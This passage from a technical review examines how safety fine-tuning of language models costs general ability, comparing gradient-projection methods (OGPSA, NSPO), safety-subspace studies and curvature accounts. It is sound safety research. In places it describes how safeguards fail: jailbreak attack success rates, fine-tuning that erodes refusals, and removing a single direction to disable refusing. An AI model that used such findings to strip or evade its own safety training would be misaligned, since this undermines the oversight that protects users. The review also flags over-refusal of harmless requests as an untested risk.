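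NSPO's guarantee is the stronger of the two for language models because updates to early layers don't change later layers' inputs on the reference text. The first layer's outputs on that text stay the same, so the second layer's inputs do too, and so on up the network. The guarantee therefore holds for thousands of steps without a refresh, provided that the restriction covers every weight matrix that trains.

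This protection allows fewer updates. OGPSA rules out two directions among billions, while NSPO rules out, in each weight matrix, every input direction in which the reference text's representations have a noticeable component. If a harmful request's representations lay entirely within those directions, no update NSPO permits could change the model's response to it, just as no update could separate two identical requests in the linear example. OGPSA could still change the response, as long as the average reference losses stayed level.

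Both guarantees apply only to the reference examples and assume plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the resulting update may no longer be orthogonal to the protected directions. To keep the guarantees, developers would have to project the final update as well as the gradient.

### Results for OGPSA

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful prompts, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. They measured safety with four sets of prompts that a model should refuse and general ability with six benchmarks. The table gives the Qwen results for fine-tuning followed by DPO.

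| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary training | With OGPSA | Change, ordinary | Change, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 65.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | +41% | +38% |
| WildChat (toxic conversations) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | +311% | +298% |
| Stereotype (questions about social groups) | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | +3% | +3% |
| StrongReject (disguised harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | +113% | +117% |
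| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −84% | −9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | −9% | −8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | −2% | −4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | −19% | −1% |
| HHH (choosing the better answer) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 0% | 0% |
| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | −14% | −7% |
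| Average change | | | | +34.0% | +42.7% |

The last row shows the main result, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues call the average gain. They report that OGPSA raised it from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. They caution that it combines very different benchmarks and should be read alongside the individual scores.

A percentage change exaggerates small differences on a benchmark where the model starts near zero. Qwen answered 144 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly before safety training, 23 after ordinary training and 131 with OGPSA. The loss from ordinary training is too large to be chance, but it is under three percentage points. SimpleQA still accounts for about six-sevenths of the difference between the two average gains. Without it, Qwen's average gain is 48.5% with OGPSA and 47.1% with ordinary training. The order reverses for Llama, with 28.6% for OGPSA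 and 31.4% for ordinary training. It also reverses for Qwen with supervised fine-tuning alone, with 42.5% for OGPSA and 46.2% for ordinary training.

Leaving out only SimpleQA, however, favors ordinary training, because WildChat distorts the average in the other direction. Qwen refused only 16% of the WildChat prompts at the start, so each extra percentage point of refusal adds more than six percentage points to the relative gain. Ordinary training gained more on WildChat in both headline comparisons. If we leave out both benchmarks, OGPSA leads again, by 17.4% to 14.1% for Qwen and 8.4% to 0.8% for Llama. The average is a poor basis for any conclusion because the leading method changes so easily with the choice of benchmarks.

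Percentage points are a more stable measure. The next table shows the average fall on the six general benchmarks and the average score on the four safety benchmarks.

| Model and training | Average loss, ordinary | Average loss, OGPSA | Safety, ordinary | Safety, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 3.3 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | 1.7 | 0.5 | 72.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, both | 5.1 | 1.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
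| Llama, fine-tuning | 2.3 | 0.6 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.0 | 0.1 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama, both | 6.3 | 1.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

OGPSA reduced the loss by more than half in all six comparisons, and safety fell noticeably in only one of them. These results are good evidence for the method, though its headline number is not. However, the researchers report no error bars, and the HHH score for Qwen with fine-tuning alone is 89.97 in the main table but 87.07 in another. Using the lower figure would raise the average loss for that setup from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

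Most of the recovered score for Qwen came from IFEval. After both stages of training, the model followed the instructions in 281 of 541 prompts without OGPSA and 346 with it. OGPSA brought little benefit on knowledge tests, with GPQA nearly unchanged and MMLU slightly lower. SimpleQA also tests knowledge, but refusals lower its score too, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many there were. OGPSA may mainly have preserved the model's willingness to answer and its tendency to follow instructions.

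Replay was less successful in these experiments. Adding 10,000 general examples to Qwen's two stages of training cut the average loss to 2.9 points, but the safety score was only 73.7. Averaging the weights before and after training gave a smaller loss of 2.4 points and a higher safety score of 77.6. Fine-tuning also took longer with replay, at 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes on its own. However, the general examples were much longer than the refusals and made up about 84% of the training text. A smaller share might have preserved more of the safety training, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried only one mixture.

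In supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, gradient projection memory reduced the average loss from 3.3 points to 2.4, about half OGPSA's reduction, and left safety at 83.6. In a separate test, an automated attack that searches for text to break a model's refusals succeeded 32% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 26% with OGPSA. After DPO, the rates were 54% without OGPSA and 24% with it.

### Which directions OGPSA protects

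The strongest evidence that the choice of direction matters comes from an experiment with out-of-date gradients. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the two reference directions only once, at the start of DPO, Qwen scored 1.50% on SimpleQA, no better than the 1.57% it scored with no projection. Refreshing the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.35%. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, with scores of 0.79% for no projection, 1.02% for fixed directions and 3.61% for refreshed ones.

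Both versions removed two directions from every update, so restricting the update cannot by itself explain the difference. The result also shows that orthogonality can be lost quickly, since the whole DPO run lasted only about 80 steps (10,000 examples in batches of 128).

The StrongReject score after DPO also rose with more frequent refreshing, from 63.6 without projection to 72.6 with a refresh every five steps and 80.6 with a refresh every two. The derivation does not predict this gain in safety, because projection shortens the safety gradient and so should slow safety training, if it has any effect on it. Unless these differences are largely chance, something other than the removal of interference must be contributing.

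It is less clear that each reference set protects its own ability. With DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.94% with the helpfulness examples alone and 3.17% with the factual examples alone, as the theory would suggest. But when the researchers replaced both sets with 200 school mathematics problems during fine-tuning, the score recovered to 3.44%, almost as much as with the factual questions. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. The recovery may have occurred because the mathematics and factual sets both pair direct questions with definite answers, so protecting either one discourages the model from refusing or evading such questions.

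The effect on mathematics itself was small. After fine-tuning with projection and the usual reference sets, the score on GSM8K, the source of those problems, was 90.8%, compared with 89.6% without projection. On AIME 2024, the scores were 9.2% and 8.8%. The number of reference examples also mattered little. Between 50 and 200 examples per set, the IFEval score varied from 61.2% to 64.3% with no clear trend, which suggests that differences of two or three points on that test could be due to chance.

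### Results for NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. On SORRY-Bench, a harder set, it fell from 34% to 17% and from 42% to 20%.

General ability hardly changed under NSPO. Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding, Qwen's average rose by 0.2 points and Llama's fell by 0.6. The largest fall was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions. Some rival methods reduced general ability far more. W-DOOR, for example, cut Qwen's score on GSM8K from 82% to 58%. By learning from judgments of helpfulness as well as safety, BFPO preserved Llama's general ability at least as well as NSPO did, but it allowed more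 harmful answers than NSPO on most of the safety tests.

Most of these rival methods do not use GRPO, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of projection. A better test compares three versions of the same algorithm. GRPO with no restriction made the models safe but reduced their general ability considerably. Adding the KL penalty preserved general ability but made the models much less safe. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the general ability. It took about 85 seconds per step on Llama, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty and 81 without it.

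This supports the claim that projection is more selective than a KL penalty, but the result depends on the penalty's weight. Niu and colleagues give that weight as 0.1 in their description of the experiments and 0.001 in their list of settings. They compare NSPO with only one weight, and another might have balanced safety and general ability better. A fair comparison would vary both the penalty's weight and the eigenvalue cut-off, then compare general ability at equal levels of safety.

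Niu and colleagues also report that more reference data protects general ability better but weakens safety. There is a good reason to expect this. Each new example can add directions to the protected set, which leaves fewer for safety training. Their numbers for Qwen give it only slight support:

| Reference examples | Average on general benchmarks | Average share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
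| 512 | 58.8% | 4.1% |
| 1,024 | 59.3% | 4.9% |
| 1,536 | 59.4% | 4.8% |
| 2,048 | 59.2% | 4.5% |

Increasing the number of examples from 512 to 1,024 had the expected effect on both measures. Beyond 1,024, general ability levelled off and safety improved slightly. All the differences are below one point, and the average share of harmful answers depends mainly on SORRY-Bench, which has only 440 prompts.

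Changing the eigenvalue cut-off had a more regular effect. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0005 protects more directions, and the average share of harmful answers rose from 4.2% to 4.7%, while the average score for general ability rose by 0.2 points. These effects were again small for a hundredfold change in the cut-off. Niu and colleagues do not report how many directions remain open to safety training at each setting, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction tightened.

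The type of reference data made almost no difference. The general average was 59.2% with code alone and 59.3% with mathematics alone, common-sense questions alone or a mixture. This resembles OGPSA's result with mathematics problems. The model may use many of the same directions for different kinds of text. If so, developers would not need a separate sample for every ability, and these methods would be protecting something more general than mathematics, coding or factual knowledge.

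Neither team tested over-refusal, the kind of interference in the Linux example. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested only the harmful requests in XSTest, which also contains harmless ones that sound harmful. Niu and colleagues include instructions for grading OR-Bench but report no scores on it. A model trained with either method could refuse many harmless requests and still do well on every benchmark the teams report.

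### The missing measurement of overlap

The explanation behind both methods assumes that ordinary safety gradients overlap with the directions that general ability depends on, but neither team reports the size of this overlap. OGPSA computes the dot product of the safety gradient with each reference direction at every step, so recording the cosine would have taken almost no extra computation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave such diagnostics to future work. Niu and colleagues could also have reported what fraction of each safety gradient their projection removed.

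NSPO's evidence on this point consists of plots, which show the weights moving further than with ordinary GRPO and the representations of general prompts moving less than under unrestricted training. The larger weight change fits the linear example, where a projected update had to be larger to have the same effect. But the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two using t-SNE, which does not preserve distances reliably. Another figure shows which words contribute most to the gradient before and after projection, but not the angle between safety and general gradients.

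Even a measured cosine would need careful interpretation, because a value near zero can still be far above chance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its original weights. Across all the weights, the cosine was only about 0.006, even where the two were meaningfully related. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is roughly 200 times what chance would produce.

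If the overlap in OGPSA were also 0.006, projection would shorten the safety gradient by about 0.002%. An ordinary safety step would raise the reference loss at 0.6% of the rate of a step of the same size aimed directly at raising it. Over a few hundred steps, this could add up to a real loss of ability or be negligible, depending on the lengths of the gradients and whether the overlap keeps the same sign. Neither is known for these experiments.

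Measuring overlap in smaller parts of a model is more informative. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, did this for attention heads, the units that let a model draw information from other words in the text. Before safety training, they computed each head's gradient on 500 harmful prompts and on 500 MMLU questions, and defined the conflict between the two as

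conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

This is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are orthogonal and 1 when they are opposed. They multiplied it by how much more the head mattered to MMLU than to refusals, which they measured by switching the head off. They then trained either the quarter of heads with the highest scores or the quarter with the lowest.

Training the high-scoring heads lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average general ability from 76.9% to 54.8%, while training the low-scoring heads lowered it only to 73.3% and produced a safer model. Llama 3.1 fell from 66.1% to 56.0% with the high-scoring heads and to 61.3% with the low-scoring heads. Training the high-scoring heads lowered Mistral's general ability by 16 points, compared with 3 for the low-scoring heads, but produced a somewhat safer model.

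These results support the view that where a safety update is made affects how much damage it does. They give weaker support to the claim that conflicting gradients are the reason, because the score also includes each head's importance to MMLU. Avoiding the heads that general ability relies on most could reduce the damage even if their gradients did not conflict. Ranking the heads by cosine alone, and then by importance alone, would distinguish the two explanations.

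## The view that safety cannot be separated from general learning

Gradient projection requires directions in which a model's weights can move to make it safer without disturbing much else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in both weights and representations and found none. They conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning, and that methods based on separate subspaces are fundamentally limited.

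They were mainly concerned with the reverse of the alignment tax, where a safe model loses safety when developers fine-tune it on new material. Several defences assume that safety occupies an identifiable subspace of the weights, which developers could use to filter the harmful part out of later updates. If that subspace existed, developers could also confine safety training to it and leave general ability alone.

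The study used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each one, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base model, which had only its initial training, from those of the chat model, and called the difference the alignment update. They used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into orthogonal directions, ranked by the size of the change along each. The top k directions form the candidate safety subspace. Projecting another update onto these directions keeps only the part inside the subspace, and subtracting that part from the update leaves only what lies outside it.

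### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace and added it to the chat model. They then tested the resulting model's mathematics on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. A subspace specific to safety should hold more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update, and should affect harmfulness much more than mathematical ability.

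As controls, they used the same number of directions, either picked at random from the alignment update or taken from a random matrix. All these subspaces held about the same share of both updates, and the share grew in proportion to the number of directions. The changes from later training were therefore not concentrated along the alignment update's main directions. However, the part of an update that did lie along them usually had more effect than an equally large part elsewhere.

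The table shows how much fine-tuning raised each score when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions and when they kept the whole update.

| Model | Mathematics, top quarter | Mathematics, random quarter | Mathematics, whole update | Harmfulness, top quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter | Harmfulness, whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8 points | +3 | +23 | +0.49 | +0.31 | +1.27 |
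| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6 | +3 | +14 | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3 | +2 | +11 | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | +1 | +7 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | +4 | +3 | +10 | +0.60 | +0.17 | +1.67 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen whatever the model is learning, good or bad. On this view, these are just the directions in which changing the weights affects the output most, so developers who restrict training to them control how much the model changes but not whether it becomes safer.

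The results from the two smallest models fit this reading well. In the three larger ones, the top directions made harmful training two to three and a half times as effective as random directions did, but made almost no difference to mathematics. One percentage point on GSM8K is about 13 questions, so chance could hide a real effect. Even so, the top directions may have more to do with refusing than with solving problems.

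The alignment update also represents safety training poorly, because it includes everything the developers taught the model after its initial training. For example, it raised Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 5% to 20%. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers to sensitive prompts. The pattern was similar, but this training had not made the models very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness rating fell from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's own chat version scores 1.74. Directions taken from such a weak safety update may differ from those involved in effective safety training.

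### Removing the harm from a mixed update

In the next experiment, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the alignment update's main directions. They hoped harmfulness would fall faster than mathematics performance, but both fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the main ones reduced mathematics performance more sharply and harmfulness at about the same rate.

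They also tried keeping only part of the mixed update. The whole update raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. Keeping the top half of the directions gave scores of 75% and 1.60, and keeping a random half gave 76% and 1.46. Either way, the model lost most of its gain in mathematics and still became more harmful than it was before the update.

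### Comparing the subspaces of different updates

A safety subspace could still exist somewhere other than the main directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that making a model safer and making it more harmful would both have to change that subspace, so the two kinds of update should overlap more with each other than with an unrelated update. To test this, they took from each update the fewest directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size. If one update needs k₁ directions and the other needs k₂, then

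overlap = (sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions) / (smaller of k₁ and k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger. When each subspace is a single direction, the overlap is the square of the cosine between them, so the two requests in the Linux example, which have a cosine of 0.8, would have an overlap of 0.64.

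Large subspaces overlap even by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. For random subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions, summing this over all k₁ × k₂ pairs of basis directions and dividing by the smaller dimension gives an expected overlap of the larger dimension divided by d. Two random planes in three-dimensional space therefore overlap by two-thirds on average, and random subspaces of 100 and 200 dimensions in a space of 4,096 overlap by about 5%.

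Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the chat models, the mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics update was closest to the safety update, and much closer to it than the harmful update was. The tests gave the same results on a model made safe with DPO.

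Part of the overlap between mathematics and harm may come from how the researchers trained the models. The mathematics and harm updates started from the same chat model and used the same settings, whereas the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training of the base model. A shared starting point can't explain the close match between mathematics and safety, because those two updates started from different weights. A comparison between two harmless tasks, such as mathematics and translation, would have helped. If they overlapped about as much as mathematics and safety, this would support the idea that all learning uses the same few directions.

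### Comparing representations

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied the overlap measure to representations. They gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and recorded the representation of the last token each model generated. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that the models have no separate region for unsafe requests.

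However, this measure compares only the directions along which representations vary, so it can miss differences in their values along those directions. Suppose every harmless request has a value near +0.8 along some direction and every harmful one has a value near −0.8. The overlap along that direction is 1, the highest possible, even though the sign alone is enough to distinguish the two groups. A model could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests very well and still produce the results that Ponkshe and colleagues found. Those results are evidence against a subspace that only harmful requests use, but their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable is a broader claim.

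### How updates can drift towards safety directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* agrees that safety depends on a small subspace of the weights, but uses the curvature of two losses to argue that starting orthogonal to that subspace gives little protection.

The paper assumes that the finished model is as safe as its training could make it. Its safety loss is then at a minimum, so a small movement of the weights raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance:

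rise in safety loss ≈ ½ × λ × distance²

Here λ is the curvature of the safety loss in the direction of movement. The paper estimated it from the model's gradients on 100 safe answers and found that it is high in a few directions and very low in most. Safety is therefore fragile only in those few directions. In a model with a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, only about a ten-millionth of a random update's squared length would fall along them.

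Fine-tuning on a new task then begins with a gradient orthogonal to the sensitive directions. If the gradient never changed direction, the weights would move in a straight line and the model would stay safe. But the best change to one weight usually depends on the values of others, so the gradient turns as the weights move. The curvature of the new task's loss determines which way it turns.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Suppose that safety depends only on b, both weights start at zero, and the loss on the new task is

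loss = −a − ab

At the start, changing b does not affect this loss, so the gradient lies entirely along a. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves a to 0.1 and leaves b at zero. Once a is no longer zero, increasing b also reduces the loss. The second step moves b by 0.01, the third by 0.02 and the fourth by about 0.03. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then early in training b is roughly t²/2 and the safety loss has risen by about λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies that increase by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden failure.

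The paper proves that the damage grows at least this fast early in training when three conditions hold: safety depends on a few high-curvature directions, the first gradient has almost no component along them, and the curvature of the new task's loss turns later updates toward them. The conclusion depends mainly on the third condition, which the paper did not measure because doing so takes too much computation for large models.

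It instead measured how much each finished update lay along the sensitive directions. With full-parameter fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice produced more of this overlap than ordinary tasks did, and also made the models more harmful. But training on 100 harmless instructions, which a gradient-matching method from earlier research had selected as likely to damage safety, raised Llama 3.2's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 without clearly raising the overlap. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Even where overlap and harmfulness rise together, the endpoint of an update does not show that it started out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then curved towards them.

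The same mathematics could apply to the alignment tax with the roles reversed. A safety update would start orthogonal to the directions that general ability depends on, then turn towards them. The paper warns that projection methods, including NSPO, address only the start of this process. But the theorem describes unrestricted training. In the two-weight example, removing the gradient's component along b at every step would keep b at exactly zero, however much the gradient turned.

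Projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training, because a fixed projection would then protect the wrong ones. This fits the finding that OGPSA improved factual answers much more when the researchers kept recomputing the protected directions.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also links the loss of safety to curvature, but describes a different change. It finds that safety training flattens the safety loss, and that harmless fine-tuning then makes it steep again, mainly in the late layers. The model still represents a request as harmful, but its late layers no longer reliably turn that information into a refusal. Bach and colleagues (2026) used curvature to repair such damage in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They report fewer harmful answers with no drop in performance on the fine-tuning task, which suggests that the damage leaves enough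 structure intact for selective repair.

### Evidence that safety training makes distinct changes

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found more separation than Ponkshe and colleagues did. They built an artificial language in which every input combines an operation with some material, and the combination determines whether the input is unsafe, as with "design a bike" and "design a bomb". They trained a small network to carry out the operations, and then to give a fixed refusal for the unsafe combinations. This let them compare the weights just before and after safety training.

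They looked closely at one weight matrix in each of the last two layers. If W is the matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, the new output for an input x is

y = Wx + ΔWx

For safe inputs, ΔWx was close to zero, so the output hardly changed. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that W does not produce for any input. Safety training had in effect added a new signal for unsafe inputs, which later parts of the network could turn into a refusal. The representations of safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters, and stronger safety training moved them further apart.

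Even a random change would lie mostly in the unused output directions. In a standard network of this kind, the matrix has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so W can't reach at least three-quarters of the output directions. Ordinary training to follow instructions is a better comparison, and it put much less of its change in those directions.

The small effect on safe inputs matters more for the alignment tax. NSPO uses projection to impose almost the same condition, that the update should leave ordinary inputs unaffected, but here the network learned it without projection. One likely reason is that the safety data, unlike the short refusals in *Safety Tax*, included safe inputs with their normal answers, which acted as replay.

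Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 by comparing the base models with their chat versions. But for Llama 2 7B, the difference between the two versions is the same alignment update that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, and it includes training to follow instructions. The clean separation between safety and other learning therefore comes from the artificial language, where the designers decided exactly what made an input unsafe.

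Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a separate stage of safety training, teaching it to refuse disguised harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A few directions accounted for most of the resulting change in the model's representations. With supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20.

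The decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the model keeps different parts of safety separate. Removing the directions one at a time is more informative. Without the main direction in layer 25, the model lost its newly learned ability to refuse. Without one of the smaller directions in layer 14, it stopped refusing requests disguised in one particular way but still refused the others. Pan and colleagues report that its general performance did not suffer. At least in this model, some of what safety training adds can therefore be removed on its own.

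### Gains from restricting later fine-tuning

If safety and usefulness were hopelessly mixed, restricting later training to protect safety should cost a lot of performance on the new task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that it need not. Their method treats the difference between the chat model and the base model as a safe direction, and penalises movement orthogonal to it:

loss = task loss + λ × (size of the orthogonal part of the update)²

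Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The penalty cut the average share of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9%, while average performance on the tasks rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. On GSM8K, harmful answers fell from 56.0% to 14.4% and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%.

It is less certain that the choice of direction explains these gains. The cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction averaged only 0.0006, so the penalty applied to nearly all of a harmful update. But random updates had a cosine of only about 0.008, so the penalty would apply to nearly all of a random update too. The method may work partly by keeping every update small.

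Penalising only movement along the alignment direction did not make the model safer, but the same result would be expected if the size of the update were what mattered, since so little of any update lies along that direction. Models trained with Lisa, a method that limits how far the weights move, gave more harmful answers on average (10.8%) than those trained with AsFT and scored slightly lower on the tasks (63.0%). This favours AsFT, though Lisa differs from it in other ways too. A plain penalty on the size of the update would be a better control.

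*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned during its long early training, because later safety training moved it only a short way from that behaviour. The paper uses the model's training history to derive a "reversion direction" towards this behaviour, then measures how closely the change in the model's representations follows that direction during harmless fine-tuning.

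The cosine was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth. All 24 measurements were higher than 99% of those expected for random directions, but this test is fairly easy to pass because real changes in representations usually follow a few common directions. Stronger evidence comes from blocking movement along the reversion direction, which reduced harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5% after 100 steps with little loss of task performance.

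This suggests that the direction helps cause the early loss of safety. However, the model still gave some harmful answers even though the blocking overshot, with a final cosine of −0.21. The paper does not claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

### Why the findings can coexist

Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter harmful learning out of an update after training had mixed it with useful learning. Methods such as OGPSA and NSPO instead keep a safety update from interfering with general ability during training, which can work even where filtering afterwards fails.

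The linear unit shows why harm and usefulness fell together in the experiment with mixed data. Suppose useful training adds a multiple of x_A to the weights, harmful training adds a multiple of x_B, and the cosine between x_A and x_B is 0.8. Removing everything along x_B from the finished update eliminates the harmful part, but it also reduces the useful part to a multiple of x_A − 0.8x_B, which has just 36% of the original effect on the answer to x_A.

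If the same restriction applies during training, the unit can compensate by taking larger steps in the remaining direction until its output for x_A is correct. This may be why AsFT, which applies its penalty throughout training, kept its performance on the new tasks. The projected safety update in the Linux example also compensated in this way, which required a larger change to the weights.

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues still matter for gradient projection. If the directions with the most effect serve every kind of learning, protecting general ability will keep safety training out of them. Safety training will then have to make larger changes in other directions, which puts unprotected abilities at more risk.

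The directions that Pan and colleagues and the reversion study found are also compatible with entanglement. A single direction can control whether a model refuses without containing all the information the model needs to decide. In Pan and colleagues' model, the main refusal direction depended on several directions in earlier layers, some of which responded to fictional settings or role-play rather than to harm itself.

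To recognise that killing a computer process is harmless and killing a person is not, a model needs the same knowledge of language it uses for other tasks. Safety training that only strengthened the final refusal signal could leave that knowledge unchanged, but it would tend to make the model refuse harmless requests too. Training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones may require changing representations that it also uses for other tasks.

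## The view that training data and objectives cause the loss

Gradient projection and the search for a safety subspace both deal with where an update falls in a network. Other researchers attribute more of the loss of general ability to the text a model trains on. People or other models write most safety examples, so fine-tuning on them teaches a model an unfamiliar way of writing as well as when to refuse. If the unfamiliar writing causes much of the loss, developers could avoid that loss by changing the examples, without modifying the gradients.

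### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the main model in *Safety Tax*. They trained it on DirectRefusal, on STAR-1 and on R1-ACT, a set of 959 examples that all follow the same three steps: understanding the request, judging whether it is harmful and working out a response. They also had s1.1-7B rewrite every example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training. They kept the original if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or discussed the instructions instead of following them.

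The table compares full-parameter fine-tuning on the original and rewritten examples, with the same settings for both. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The safety score is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful prompts. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
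|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy but lowered safety by three points, mainly on disguised harmful requests. Results were similar for s1.1-32B on a slightly different set of tests, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

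With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss. STAR-1's reasoning was already varied, whereas DirectRefusal repeats one short thought and R1-ACT repeats one structure. Rewriting probably made those two datasets more varied as well as more familiar in style, and it probably lengthened DirectRefusal's reasoning. Much of the large gain could therefore come from no longer training the model on a fixed template.

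Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the test setup rather than lost ability. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored 11.0% after training on the original STAR-1 text and 7.6% after training on the rewritten text, both close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The chat model it came from scores 57.4%. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, so the model may often have run out of tokens or answered in the wrong format.

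Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of unfamiliar text. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600, rewriting more of the examples raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include a run with 600 original examples, yet the two runs differ by more than 12 points. Accuracy was higher when the trained model's responses to MATH500 problems were more similar to the original model's, a similarity they use to measure distribution shift.

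This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, because both quantities are results of training. A model that answers an algebra problem with a stock refusal will score badly on both similarity and accuracy, whatever caused the refusal. A better test would measure how unlikely the training text is under the original model, before this training begins.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model predicts the text used for its safety training. They had each model write its own safety data by giving it harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, mixed in the model's own answers to benign prompts, and trained the model on the result with LoRA, leaving out the added instruction. Their measure was perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty and rises as the words become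 more surprising. Qwen3-1.7B's own safety text had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1.

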